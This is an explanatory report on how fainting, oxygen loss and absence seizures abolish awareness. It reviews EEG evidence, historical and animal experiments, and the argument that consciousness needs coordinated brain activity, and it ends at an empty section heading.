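# How fainting, epileptic seizures and sensory overload remove awareness, and what they show about the brain activity it needs

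## Awareness, neural activity and coordination

Fainting and epileptic seizures are common causes of a brief loss of consciousness. In a faint (syncope), blood flow to the whole brain drops too low. The person goes limp and usually regains consciousness soon after the flow returns. In an epileptic seizure, groups of neurons discharge abnormally. Depending on where the discharge begins and how far it spreads, the person may stare, convulse, or stay fully alert with one hand twitching. There is little evidence that stimulation alone can end awareness, although sensory overload from overwhelming noise, pain or fright is often named as a third cause.

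Neuroscientists compare these cases because they remove awareness in different ways. When the brain loses its blood supply, most of its activity stops, so the loss of experience is not surprising. Seizures are harder to explain. Neurons keep firing, in some seizures far more than in ordinary waking life, yet the person still appears to be unaware. A natural explanation is that awareness needs brain areas to work together in some particular way, and that active cells alone are not enough. Whether this is right depends on how awareness, activity and working together are defined, and on how anyone could tell that a person has stopped being aware.

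### Awareness, wakefulness, responsiveness and memory

Awareness means having experiences, whether of oneself or of the surroundings. This report uses "consciousness" as a synonym, except where a source separates the two. Awareness does not require being awake, since dreams are experiences too. Wakefulness is the state of being aroused, usually with the eyes open. Responsiveness is an observable reaction to a question or a stimulus. A child who pretends to be asleep is aware but does not respond. Memory comes later and can fail on its own, so someone woken by a phone call at night may hold a sensible conversation and not remember it in the morning.

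Doctors cannot observe a patient's experience directly. Open eyes are weak evidence of awareness, since a person can be awake without being aware. Doctors therefore rely on whether the patient responds at the time and what the patient remembers afterwards. According to *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* (2021), clinicians still use lack of responsiveness as their criterion, even though it is conceptually distinct from lack of experience.

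Both checks can miss awareness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) explains that to squeeze a hand on request, a patient must perceive the command, be sufficiently aroused, select the action and have a working path from brain to muscle. A failure at any of these steps looks the same from the bedside. The best-known demonstration comes from surgery, where anaesthetists can use a tourniquet to keep the muscle-paralysing drug out of one forearm and then ask the apparently unconscious patient to squeeze. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026) summarises 22 studies of this technique, in which 393 of 1,131 patients responded at some point. Such patients may remember nothing after the operation, according to *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?* (2022), so a lack of memory is also weak evidence that a patient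 was unaware.

Unresponsive people may also be having experiences unrelated to their surroundings. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, gave 39 healthy young men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding to recorded sentences. The researchers then woke those they could while the drug was still running and asked what they had experienced. The men reported some experience, most often a dream, in 80% of these interviews, compared with 71% after ordinary sleep. Only three participants showed any sign of having noticed their surroundings. The percentages include people who felt sure they had experienced something but could not say what, and the researchers could not rouse about a quarter of the anaesthetised men for an interview. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that an unresponsive person is experiencing nothing.

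### Seizure types and the clinical test of consciousness

*Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) sets out the International League Against Epilepsy's current scheme, which has four main classes and 21 seizure types. Focal seizures start in networks within one hemisphere. Generalised seizures start somewhere in networks that span both hemispheres and rapidly engage those networks, though not the entire cortex, the brain's outer layer. The other two classes are for seizures that doctors cannot yet identify as focal or generalised, and for those about which they have no useful information except that a seizure took place.

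Two types of generalised seizure matter most for the study of awareness. In a typical absence seizure, the person abruptly stops, stares blankly and usually does not respond, then resumes what they were doing. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) gives a median length of 7 seconds. During the seizure, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, shows sharp spikes and slow waves on both sides of the head, repeating regularly about three times a second. A generalised tonic-clonic seizure is the convulsion most people associate with epilepsy. The muscles stiffen, then jerk at a slowing rhythm, for a median of 80 seconds in all, and the person typically remains unconscious for a time after the jerking stops. Doctors call the seizure itself the ictal period and its aftermath the postictal period.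 A focal seizure can also spread to both hemispheres and end in the same kind of convulsion.

For focal seizures, doctors must decide whether consciousness was preserved or impaired. The League bases this decision on responsiveness and awareness, which it defines narrowly as the ability to recall the seizure afterwards. Doctors test responsiveness with spoken questions and simple movements. The League's 2017 scheme relied on awareness alone. Beniczky and colleagues explain that the word translated badly into several languages, that recall is often impossible to assess in children under four or five, and that many clinicians had been writing "impaired awareness" for patients who had only failed to respond.

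The position paper counts a seizure as one with impaired consciousness if either recall or responsiveness is impaired. In their later practical guide, Beniczky and colleagues keep that rule for cases where the doctor could test only one of the two, partly for driving safety. Where the doctor tested both and only one was impaired, they advise considering whether consciousness was in fact preserved. A seizure can take away memory alone, paralyse the limbs, or prevent the person from understanding speech, and each of these can be mistaken for a loss of consciousness.

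In one of the League's own worked examples, a woman of 25 has seizures that begin with 30 seconds of an intense feeling that familiar music is playing. She hears people talking but cannot make out what they mean, and she does not react to voice or touch. Her doctors record a focal seizure with impaired consciousness, although she was plainly experiencing something and could describe it. *What Does Epilepsy Tell Us About the Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* (2011) handles such cases by separating the level of consciousness, meaning general alertness and the capacity to respond, from its content, meaning the experience itself. At the start of some temporal-lobe seizures, content can become richer than usual while the level stays normal.

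### What neurons do and what an EEG records

*Perturbation of Brain Oscillations after Ischemic Stroke* describes how a resting neuron keeps its interior about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside by pumping charged atoms (ions) across its membrane. Signals from other neurons open channels in the membrane. When positive ions flow in, the voltage rises, and if it rises far enough, the neuron fires, sending a sharp pulse called an action potential down its output fibre to its synapses (contacts with other cells). There the pulse triggers the release of chemicals that cause small voltage changes in the receiving cells, making some more likely to fire and others less likely.

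Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012) explain in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* that currents at synapses usually contribute more to an EEG than action potentials do, because of their timing. According to the figures in *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* (2007), an action potential reaches 70 to 110 millivolts but lasts about 0.3 milliseconds, so pulses from neighbouring cells rarely coincide. The voltage changes at synapses are much smaller, at most 10 millivolts, but they last long enough, 10 to 20 milliseconds, to overlap and add up. The pyramidal cells of the cortex also stand side by side with their main branches parallel, so their electric fields reinforce each other. A scalp electrode picks up a smoothed sum over at least 10 square centimetres of cortex.

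A large EEG wave means that many cells are acting together. Suppose a million cells each contribute one unit of voltage, sometimes up and sometimes down. If they all rise and fall in step, the peak is a million units. If they vary independently, their contributions mostly cancel, and the typical sum is around a thousand, the square root of a million. Bringing the cells into step therefore makes the wave about a thousand times larger without any additional action potentials.

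Raising the firing rate does far less. Brake and Khadra (2025), in *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG*, used detailed computer models of neurons to calculate the signal that action potentials would produce if every cell in the brain fired independently of the others. Even at 100 times a second, an unrealistically high rate for a whole brain, the signal barely reached the background noise of a good amplifier. In their equations the power of this signal is proportional to the firing rate, so its height grows only with the square root: doubling every cell's rate makes the trace about 40% taller. The simulation leaves out the synaptic currents that all this firing would set off, so it does not prove that busier neurons leave no mark on an EEG. But a larger wave can even accompany less firing. In the computer model of the cortex and thalamus in *Relating Alpha Power and Phase to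 Population Firing and Hemodynamic Activity* (2015), average firing went down as the alpha rhythm, a common EEG wave, grew. (The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex.)

In descriptions of seizures, an EEG "spike" is a sharp deflection in the summed signal of many cells, although neuroscientists also use the word for one neuron's action potential. A low-amplitude EEG can occur even when the brain is active. *What Does Epilepsy Tell Us About the Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* describes Moruzzi and Magoun's classic finding that activating the brainstem's arousal system produces a low-amplitude, fast EEG resembling that of the waking state. A nearly flat trace could therefore come from silent neurons or from active ones that are out of step, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

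### Firing rate, synchrony and coordination

Firing rate is how often a neuron fires. Synchrony is a statistical tendency of signals from different neurons or areas to rise and fall together. Coordination also requires areas to influence one another while each keeps a distinct pattern of its own. In a restaurant kitchen, firing rate would be how fast each cook chops, and synchrony would be all the cooks chopping on the same beat. Coordination would be each cook doing a different job and adjusting it to the others' work, such as putting the fish in the pan when the sauce is nearly ready. If the cooks only chopped in time with one another, they would be busy but would not produce a meal.

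Neurons' firing rates and synchrony can vary separately. In an animal experiment reported in *Epidural cerebellar stimulation drives widespread neural synchrony* (2021), electrical stimulation of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, increased correlated firing among 2,425 pairs of neurons in the motor cortex by about 30%, while some individual neurons fired faster and others more slowly.

Some synchrony may well be part of how healthy brain areas coordinate. Cortical neurons are especially sensitive to inputs that arrive together. *Spatial computation with gamma oscillations* (2014) argues that synchronous firing can therefore strengthen the effect of one group of cells on another without an increase in firing rate. But if two areas produce exactly the same signal, the second adds no information to the first, even though a measure of synchrony will give them a perfect score. Mathematical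 measures of complexity are meant to distinguish coordination from this kind of duplication.

### The claim in two strengths

The weaker version of the claim is that neurons, including those in the cortex, can be active while the person experiences nothing, so neural activity is not sufficient for awareness. The stronger version is that awareness requires coordination among brain areas, no matter how active those areas are. Someone can accept the weaker version and reject the stronger, for instance by holding that the additional requirement is arousal.

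One secure case of an active cortex without experience would establish that activity is not sufficient for awareness. Absence seizures do not clearly provide one, because a person who stares through a seizure and remembers nothing may still have had experiences. Anaesthesia studies show that people can have experiences without responding at the time or recalling them later. *What Does Epilepsy Tell Us About the Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* presents a different kind of evidence, from brain imaging. Activity in the association areas of the frontal and parietal lobes fell during absence seizures and rose during tonic-clonic seizures. Both kinds of seizure impair consciousness, so more activity in those areas does not simply mean more awareness. A defender of a purely quantitative account could reply that awareness needs activity within some middle range.

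The claim that awareness requires coordination is harder to establish, because one clear case of awareness without coordination would refute it. Cases where both disappear together fit the claim but don't prove it. Scheinin and colleagues regard it as indisputable that communication between brain areas breaks down in unconscious states, but they note that overall brain activity also falls in those states, so either change could explain the loss of awareness. Seizures can help separate the two explanations, because activity need not fall during a seizure. However, a seizure may also disrupt the arousal system, and the loss of coordination could be a by-product of that disruption. Theories of consciousness also differ over which areas would have to coordinate, and how.

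"Neural incoherence" is a convenient name for the loss of coordination, but it can be mistaken for low synchrony. Dulko, Kilianski and colleagues (2026), in *Midline thalamic neurons show early hypersynchrony during absence seizures in mouse models*, recorded about 2,000 neurons in 26 brain structures of mice and found that in most of those structures the cells fired rhythmically and in synchrony during seizures. In human patients, *EEG phase synchronization during absence seizures* (2023) reports that synchrony at the start of an absence seizure is about twice its average between seizures. The term therefore has to cover uniform synchrony as well as disorder and silence, because all three lack coordination.

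Synchrony between neurons varies during seizures. Most focal seizures seem to become synchronous towards their end, according to an analysis cited in the same 2023 study. In status epilepticus, a seizure that does not stop by itself in the usual time, synchrony rises and falls. *Pathophysiology of Status Epilepticus Revisited* (2025) reports that some researchers have recorded desynchronised activity at the height of an episode and argue that neurons synchronise only as the episode gives way to recovery.

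## Fainting and oxygen loss: how a brain without blood flow loses awareness

Between 30 and 40% of people faint at least once in their lives, according to *Syncope* (Thijs, 2008), and they usually stay unconscious for no more than 20 seconds. They faint because too little blood reaches the brain, so its neurons run short of oxygen and stop signalling to one another. A deep faint cannot show whether awareness needs coordination between neurons as well as activity, because the cortex has lost both. The seconds just before and after are more useful, because the cortex is still active for a short time while awareness fades or returns.

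### From trigger to blackout

Blood flows through the brain because the pressure in the arteries pushes it there. van Dijk, van Rossum and Thijs (2020), in *Timing of Circulatory and Neurological Events in Syncope*, write that pressure as a product:

blood pressure = stroke volume × heart rate × total peripheral resistance

Stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. Total peripheral resistance is the resistance to blood flow from the body's vessels, mainly the small arteries. Because blood pressure is the product of heart rate, stroke volume and this resistance, moderate falls in two of them can produce a very low pressure. If stroke volume drops by 30% and heart rate by 40% while resistance stays the same, the pressure falls to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of its starting value. An average pressure of 90 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) becomes 38.

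In the most common kind of faint, the nervous system lowers blood pressure in response to a trigger, such as standing still, coughing, a heavy meal, the prick of a needle, pain or fear. Nobody knows why such different events set off such a similar response. When someone faints from standing, blood first collects in the veins of the lower body. Less of it returns to the heart, so the heart pumps less with each beat and blood pressure falls gradually over several minutes. Then, often in the last minute before the faint, the vagus nerve, which links the brainstem to the heart, may slow the heartbeat or stop it, whereas a healthy heart normally speeds up when pressure falls.

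When blood pressure drops, the brain's blood vessels widen and keep the flow roughly constant, a response called autoregulation. It works down to about 60 mmHg, and below that the flow falls along with the pressure. Even its faster component takes between 2 and 10 seconds, which is too slow if the heart stops suddenly. As van Dijk and colleagues describe, the pressure can halve within 3 seconds of the last heartbeat. After 10 to 15 seconds it settles at 10 to 20 mmHg, and the blood stops moving. The person loses consciousness before then, about 8 seconds after the last beat. People typically notice nothing wrong for the first 3 or 4 of those 8 seconds, so they have very little time to lie down.

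A person can faint without their heart stopping. Doctors can provoke fainting by strapping a person to a table and tilting it until they are nearly upright. In about a third of 35 such faints in which the heart paused, the pause began less than 3 seconds before the person lost consciousness or after they had lost it, which was too late to have caused the faint. Their blood pressure had already fallen too far for other reasons. This is one reason a pacemaker does not reliably prevent fainting.

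Symptoms tend to follow a regular order. According to *Symptoms and signs of syncope* (2009), thinking becomes unclear first, and then the eyes fix straight ahead and the person looks frozen. The field of vision narrows and loses its colour before sight goes completely. Hearing may go after that. The person loses consciousness as the eyeballs turn upwards. Thijs attributes the greying and blacking out to a lack of blood in the retina, at the back of the eye. A person who can no longer see may therefore still be aware and able to hear people talking.

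### Why neurons stop signalling before they die

Neurons use much of their energy to pump out the ions that enter them when they signal. The pumps run on the molecule ATP, and neurons need oxygen to make almost all of it. The brain stores only a little ATP and oxygen.

When oxygen runs short, transmission at the synapses is among the first things to fail. The sending cell releases less of its chemical messenger, and adenosine, a breakdown product of ATP, builds up outside the cells and reduces that release further. In many neurons, low ATP also opens channels that let potassium ions out, which makes the inside of the cell more negative and the cell harder to fire.

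None of this kills the neuron. The uneven distribution of ions across its membrane is like a charged battery that runs down slowly when few signals are coming in. If blood returns within a minute or so, the cell still has most of its charge and can soon signal again. If the shortage continues, the pumps fall too far behind, ions flood across the membrane and the voltage collapses. Calcium entering the cell then starts to damage it, though the cell does not die immediately.

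Normal blood flow in the human brain is around 50 millilitres per 100 grams of tissue per minute. In the 1970s, Astrup, Symon and colleagues found that the cortex of baboons stopped producing an electrical response to stimulation when flow fell to about 15, but its cells did not lose large amounts of potassium until flow reached about 6. Between those levels, the neurons were silent but could still recover.

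The brainstem withstands a lack of blood better than the cortex does, so signs of brainstem failure appear later in a faint. In both places, the loss of function can begin with a burst of unwanted activity, because the cells that normally restrain others have stopped doing so. Van Dijk and colleagues explain the mumbling and roving eye movements of some fainting patients in this way.

### Stopping the blood supply on purpose

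During the Second World War, some American pilots lost consciousness as they came out of steep dives. Ralph Rossen, Herman Kabat and John Anderson, working in Minnesota, tried to reproduce the problem on the ground and published their results in 1943. They built an inflatable collar that squeezed the arteries at the base of the neck and reached full pressure in an eighth of a second. Either the subject or the researcher could release it at any time.

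According to *Acute Arrest of Cerebral Circulation in Man Revisited* (Smith, 2007), the team first tested themselves and their associates, seven people in all, in 20 trials of 6 to 30 seconds. They then tested young men from a state prison and a reformatory, and patients in a state psychiatric hospital. *Between life and death*, a review of brain activity around death, identifies the patients as people with schizophrenia and calls the study unethical. Smith defends it by the standards of the day, noting that the prisoners had volunteered and that Kabat had already tested the method on dogs. This defence is weaker for the work on the hospital patients. American rules on consent for patients in research came only in the 1960s.

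The main results come from 341 tests on 129 healthy men aged 20 to 25. They lost consciousness after 4 to 10 seconds without blood flow to the brain and recovered 3 to 11.5 seconds after it returned. The team saw no lasting harm. Several men had brief convulsions, mostly after the collar was released. Nobody had convulsions when blood flow returned as soon as the eyes stopped moving.

The eye movements are the most useful part of the experiment for studying awareness. Each man followed a pendulum or the examiner's finger with his eyes. His eyes stopped moving half a second to a second before he lost consciousness, and the men said afterwards that they could still see then but could not move their eyes. An observer who relied only on the eye test would have judged them unconscious slightly too early.

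People black out after about the same time in both situations, even though the collar cuts off the flow almost at once and blood pressure takes seconds to fall after a last heartbeat. Much of the delay is probably the time the brain takes to use up the oxygen it already has. However, extra blood in the head does not seem to help much. When the researchers first applied a light pressure that trapped blood in the heads of seven men, the men blacked out as quickly as before, although they recovered 2 to 3 seconds sooner.

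When a pilot turns tightly or pulls out of a dive, the acceleration forces blood away from the head, and it pools in the abdomen and limbs. The brain is roughly 30 centimetres above the heart in a seated person, and lifting blood that far takes about 23 mmHg of pressure in ordinary gravity. At four times gravity it takes about 93 mmHg, which is all of a typical average arterial pressure. *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness* describes how researchers studied this by spinning pilots in centrifuges while filming them and monitoring their bodies. Whinnery and Forster (2013) pooled data from nearly 900 such blackouts. When the acceleration rose quickly, the pilots lost consciousness after about nine seconds on average, much as in the other experiments.

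Thin air also removes awareness, but more slowly. At high altitude, blood keeps reaching the brain but carries too little oxygen. The timing varies because the lungs and blood still hold some oxygen at first and the body responds by breathing harder. According to *Death by nitrogen anoxia*, people who breathe pure nitrogen lose consciousness after a longer and less predictable delay than the 7 to 8 seconds it takes when the brain's blood supply is blocked. The US Federal Aviation Administration's tables give pilots without extra oxygen 3 to 5 minutes of "useful consciousness" at 25,000 feet and 15 to 20 seconds at 40,000. These figures measure how long someone can still act sensibly, so a pilot who has passed the limit may still be awake and having experiences.

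### Slow waves and the flat trace

In the 1950s the French neurologist Henri Gastaut recorded the EEG while patients' hearts paused. *The electroencephalogram in syncope* (Komagamine, 2018) summarises his findings. When the pause lasted about 7 to 13 seconds, slow waves often appeared on both sides of the brain at once, but patients did not always lose consciousness when this happened. When the heart stopped for more than about 14 seconds, the patient's body jerked once or twice, with no matching change in the EEG. A convulsion caused by an epileptic discharge would be expected to come with such a change.

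Later researchers have sorted the EEGs of fainting people into two patterns. In the "slow" pattern, larger, slower waves replace the quick, low waves of the waking brain, then disappear as the person recovers. In the "slow-flat-slow" pattern, slow waves appear, the trace goes flat for some seconds, and slow waves return before the normal rhythm does. The second pattern is associated with a more severe loss of blood flow.

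The EEG usually slows and weakens when the circulation stops, but not always. *Electroencephalographic changes during brief cardiac arrest in humans* (1990) reports on ten lightly anaesthetised patients who were having defibrillators implanted. Testing the devices briefly stopped the circulation 93 times. The EEG changed in 82 of these episodes, on average 10.2 seconds after the last normal heartbeat. In 67 of them it slowed and weakened. In nine, waves in the theta range (about 4 to 7 a second) grew larger, and in six, waves slower than these disappeared. Half the patients showed more than one kind of change, so the same brain can respond differently to apparently identical events. Because the patients were already under anaesthesia, the study cannot show when awareness would have ended.

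The most detailed human evidence comes from Leiden in the Netherlands. In *The semiology of tilt-induced reflex syncope in relation to electroencephalographic changes*, Van Dijk, Thijs and colleagues (2014) analysed, second by second, video and EEG recordings of 69 people who fainted on a tilt table. The participants were aged 12 to 84 (*Symptoms, Signs, and EEG Changes During Reflex Syncope*, 2014). Those whose EEG went flat had lower blood pressure, longer gaps between heartbeats and longer periods of unconsciousness than those whose EEG only slowed.

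People usually lost consciousness during the first slow phase, before the EEG went flat, and regained it during the second slow phase. The team judged this by outward signs such as a vacant expression or a dropping head. Limb jerks occurred while the EEG was slow and stopped when it went flat, which suggests that they need a working cortex. Roving eye movements and noisy breathing appeared only in the flat phase, when the cortex had shut down and the brainstem was starting to fail.

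The EEG pattern has little to do with how dramatic a faint looks. In the Leiden recordings, people whose EEG went flat were no more likely to jerk their arms than people whose EEG only slowed. Reported rates of jerking also depend on who observes the faint. Thijs cites figures of 90% for healthy people filmed while fainting on purpose, 46% for blood donors, and 13% for ordinary faints described by eyewitnesses.

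### Awake but unable to act

In neurogenic orthostatic hypotension, damaged nerves fail to tighten the arteries when a person stands up, so blood pressure drops. It may then settle at a level high enough to keep the person conscious but too low for them to decide to do anything. Some patients remain in this state for minutes, while other people pass through it in seconds. According to van Dijk and colleagues, such patients freeze where they stand or sit, and may stay there until someone pulls them onto a chair or a bed. The researchers call this an "inability to act" and suspect that doctors often mistake it for sleep or a movement problem.

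The same thing can happen for a few seconds in a fast faint, and the frozen eyes of the men in the neck-cuff experiment may be an example. It matters because responsiveness is the usual stand-in for awareness, and these patients don't respond even though, on the Leiden group's account, they are aware. Their case is unusual because they can apparently move but don't decide to, whereas a patient with paralysed limbs knows what to do but can't do it.

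A slow EEG is just as hard to interpret on its own. *Cardiovascular and Cerebral Responses During a Vasovagal Reaction Without Syncope* (Aebi, Bourdillon and colleagues, 2019) describes a 20-year-old man who nearly fainted while researchers were recording him as he sat waiting to begin a cycling experiment. Over about five minutes his average blood pressure fell to around 40 mmHg, well below the level at which autoregulation normally fails, and a measure of oxygen in his brain fell by about 15%. He turned pale and slumped a little, his vision darkened, and his hearing became dull. His fast EEG rhythms weakened and the activity shifted towards slower frequencies. Yet he stayed conscious and could tell the researchers that he felt unwell.

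The paper uses "flattening" for the weakening of the fast rhythms, which is a milder change than the flat phase in the Leiden study. It also reports only a single case, and nobody can say how much more his EEG would have had to slow before he passed out. The case is consistent with Gastaut's observation that slow waves can appear in people who remain conscious.

### Fainting in mice

A human EEG cannot show what each neuron is doing in a faint. Lovelace, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Vagal sensory neurons mediate the Bezold–Jarisch reflex and induce syncope*, found a way to make mice faint on cue and recorded individual neurons directly. They genetically modified sensory neurons of the vagus nerve to respond to light. Many of these neurons run from the wall of the heart's main pumping chambers to a small area of the brainstem, and the team placed an optical fibre above that area.

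When the researchers switched on a light flashing 20 times a second, the mice fell over within a few seconds and lay still. Their heart rate, blood pressure and breathing all dropped. EEG power between 8 and 100 cycles a second fell by more than half. Their pupils widened and their eyes rolled, as happens when people faint. Control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not react this way.

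The team then held the mice's heads still and lowered fine probes into the brain to record thousands of neurons. As the faint began, most of these neurons stopped firing. The EEG in these mice was therefore weak because most neurons were silent, not because they were firing out of step. Brain activity also falls when a mouse stops moving its face, so the team checked whether this could explain the drop. They built a model that predicted each neuron's firing from facial movements, and the actual drop was much larger than the model predicted.

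The periventricular zone of the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain that helps regulate the body, was the only recorded area that remained significantly more active than expected during the faint. Lovelace and colleagues suppressed or activated this zone with drugs that act on genetically modified cells. The mice stayed in the faint longer when the zone was suppressed. Activating it made them more aroused to begin with and quicker to recover, and two mice that had fainted before no longer did. The effects on the heart and blood pressure were the same in both cases.

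From this, Lovelace and colleagues suggest that a brain circuit helps to bring on and maintain a faint, in addition to the loss of blood flow. As further support, they note that neurons across the brain responded to the light within about 8 to 60 milliseconds, whereas blood flow in the brain began to fall only after about 200 milliseconds. But this early response was a rise in firing, and the faint came about 6 to 8 seconds later, when blood flow had already dropped.

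Atropine, a drug that blocks the vagus nerve's effect on the heart, kept the heart from pausing in another experiment. The mice still fainted, but later. Their blood flow also still fell, though later and less sharply, and most of the mice that fainted differed from those that did not in how far their flow fell and how long it stayed low. This experiment therefore also does not show that a mouse can faint with a normal blood supply to the brain. The evidence that the hypothalamic zone changes how long a faint lasts is stronger, because the circulation responded in the same way whether the zone was active or suppressed.

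It is also unclear how well findings in mice apply to people. Thijs notes that this kind of fainting does not seem to occur spontaneously in animals. People with transplanted hearts can faint even though surgeons have cut the nerves between the heart and the brain, so the pathway that Lovelace and colleagues found cannot be the only trigger in humans. Mice also cannot report when their experience stops, so the researchers relied on the EEG, the eyes and the lack of movement.

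### What the slow phase says about coordination

The flat phase shows only that awareness needs neural activity, which hardly anyone disputes. The slow phase is a better test of the coordination account. During it, the person is often already unconscious, but the cortex is still active enough to produce large waves and, apparently, to drive the jerking of the limbs. On the coordination account, awareness is lost because the areas of the cortex share a slow rhythm and no longer keep distinct patterns of activity. This would fit the claim that active neurons are not enough for awareness.

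However, there are two problems with using it as evidence. First, the brain is also short of oxygen during the slow phase, so the total amount of activity may be falling too, and a scalp EEG doesn't measure that well. Someone who thinks awareness depends on the amount of activity can say that activity had dropped below the necessary level. Second, slow waves sometimes appear in people who are still conscious. A defender of the coordination account could reply that the slowing in those people was not deep or widespread enough. This is plausible, but supporting it would require measuring how brain areas were influencing one another just before and just after consciousness was lost, and slow waves alone don't show that.

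The mouse experiment gives some support to the idea that arousal matters separately. Changing the activity of one small zone changed how long the mice's faints lasted without affecting their circulation. Coordination across the cortex may well have changed too, but perhaps because arousal changed.

### Experiences during a faint, and forgetting them

Many people who faint later describe what they experienced. Lempert, Bauer and Schmidt (1994) filmed 42 healthy volunteers who made themselves faint by breathing rapidly, standing up quickly and then straining against a closed airway. About 60% of them described seeing or hearing things that were not there. Some of these experiences resembled near-death experiences, with feelings of peace or of leaving the body.

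Charlotte Martial and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure with a dense array of EEG electrodes. Of the 22 volunteers who fainted, eight had an experience that counted as near-death-like on a standard questionnaire. Their EEGs showed stronger activity in several frequency bands, including the slow ones, than those of the other volunteers. It is too early to rely on a result from a group of eight, but if it holds up in larger groups, it would be another reason not to treat slow activity as a sign that experience has stopped.

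Neither study shows that anyone had an experience while the cortex was silent. The volunteers gave their reports after waking up, so the reports can't establish when an experience happened. A vivid scene could have occurred as consciousness was fading, or in the second slow phase as it returned, and seemed to fill the whole interval. The same problem applies to centrifuge blackouts, which *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness* proposes as a model for near-death experiences. Researchers can repeat these blackouts and record the pilot's body throughout, but they still depend on the pilot's memory to learn what the pilot experienced.

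On his third trial, one prisoner in the neck-cuff study had a convulsion after five and a half seconds, regained consciousness, and fainted again, three times in all. In an unusually clear account of coming round, which Smith reproduces, he wrote that he knew people had asked him a few times how he felt, but he could not tell them until his head cleared some seconds later. If his memory was right, he heard and understood questions while he appeared unresponsive.

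Other people forget the moments before a faint. This amnesia may be more common than doctors used to think, especially in older people. After a very fast faint, a person may realize only on waking that something went wrong. Memory is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is aware at the deepest point of a faint. The main evidence that they are unconscious then is physiological. The cortex produces almost no measurable activity, and there is no good reason to think it could support an experience in that state.

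### Activity in the dying brain

If the heart does not start again, the same shortage of oxygen leads to death. Some recordings show a burst of fast brain activity before death. *Between life and death* describes an early surge of high-frequency EEG patterns after oxygen loss, followed by a progressive shutdown of the cortex.

The best-known animal evidence comes from Jimo Borjigin and colleagues (2013), who stopped the hearts of nine anaesthetised rats. Within the first 30 seconds, gamma waves (brain waves above roughly 25 cycles a second) became highly coherent across the brain, meaning the signals at different electrodes kept a steady relation to one another. By some of the team's measures, the coherence was greater than when the same rats were awake. In 2023 the group reported recordings from four comatose patients who died after doctors withdrew their ventilators. Two of the four showed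 a surge of gamma activity and stronger connections between brain areas, while the other two did not.

Borjigin and colleagues see the surge as a possible basis for near-death experiences, which is a reasonable hypothesis. The finding is interesting for the coordination account because the signals became more closely related as well as stronger. But there is no evidence that any of the animals or patients was aware. The rats had been under anaesthesia and the patients were in a coma. None survived, so the patients could not report any experience. Both patients with a surge had a history of seizures, which makes it harder to know how typical they were. Muscle activity can also contaminate recordings of fast rhythms on a scalp EEG, and coherence is a form of synchrony, which does not prove awareness.

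The surge may not be a normal part of fainting either. In the man whom Aebi and colleagues recorded, gamma activity fell as he came close to passing out. But he never lost his blood supply completely, so his case is not directly comparable to those of the dying patients.

Patients who survive a cardiac arrest can be interviewed afterwards. The resuscitation researcher Sam Parnia and his colleagues measured the EEG while medical staff tried to restart patients' hearts. In comments reported by MDedge, a medical news outlet, Parnia said that flat traces had changed to normal or near-normal patterns, in some cases up to about an hour into resuscitation. The recordings suggest that the cortex can resume organised activity during resuscitation, which makes sense because chest compressions send some blood to the brain. Parnia also took them as confirmation that people can have lucid consciousness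 while they appear unconscious, but to show that the patients were lucid, researchers would need one who later described something that could be matched to the minutes when the EEG had recovered.

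## Absence seizures: awareness interrupted by a regular rhythm

A child in an absence seizure loses contact with the surroundings about as abruptly as someone who faints, but the brain still has its blood supply, and many neurons in the cortex and thalamus keep firing throughout. Absences are therefore better than fainting for testing whether brain activity is enough for awareness. They are also harder to explain, because the same EEG rhythm can stop a child's behaviour in one seizure and leave it intact in the next.

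### How the cortex and thalamus keep the rhythm going

Most of what researchers know about the mechanism comes from rats and mice with inherited absence seizures, especially the Genetic Absence Epilepsy Rats from Strasbourg (Strasbourg rats). The rhythm of their seizures is faster than in children, at 5 to 11 cycles a second instead of 3 or 4. In *Clinical and experimental insight into pathophysiology, comorbidity and therapy of absence seizures*, Crunelli, Lőrincz and colleagues (2020) review the recordings and conclude that the cortex starts the seizure, then sustains it together with the thalamus.

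The loop has three main groups of cells. Pyramidal cells in the deep layers of the cortex send signals down to the thalamus. Relay cells in the thalamus send signals back up. The reticular nucleus, a thin shell of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, receives signals from both and quietens the relay cells. One cycle runs roughly like this:

1. Many deep cortical cells fire at nearly the same moment, and the EEG shows a sharp spike.
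2. Their signals excite both the relay cells and the reticular cells. The connection to the reticular cells is stronger, and many of these respond with a rapid burst of action potentials.
3. The burst inhibits the relay cells, which can then fire only in a narrow window around the EEG spike. Those that do fire send a volley back to the cortex.
4. Most cells in both places go quiet while the EEG shows a slow wave. Then the cortical cells fire again and the next cycle begins.

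The quiet phase helps prepare the next burst. Many of these cells have T-type calcium channels, which stop working when a cell stays near its usual voltage and recover only when the cell's interior becomes more negative. After such a pause, a modest excitation opens the channels, calcium flows in, and the cell fires several times in quick succession.

Experiments on awake rats suggest that the rhythm comes from the cortex. For about 25 years, most researchers had thought that the thalamus generated it by itself, but their evidence came largely from slices of brain tissue that lacked the normal connections with the cortex. When researchers blocked the T-type channels in the region of the rats' cortex where the seizures start, or in the reticular nucleus, the rats had far fewer seizures. Blocking them in the relay cells for touch made no difference. But the cortex leads the thalamus for only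 about the first half second, and after that either can be ahead in a given cycle.

It is less clear how closely this matches absence seizures in children. The cortical areas that change first differ between children, but are mostly the same across seizures in any one child. *The potential of laminar functional MRI in refining the understanding of epilepsy* (2025) still describes the onset of absence seizures as debated. Some researchers doubt that the rodent discharges are seizures, because wild-caught rats have them too. Crunelli and colleagues reply that most discharges in wild rats last less than a second, and that children can also have very short discharges without any visible lapse.

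### What individual neurons do

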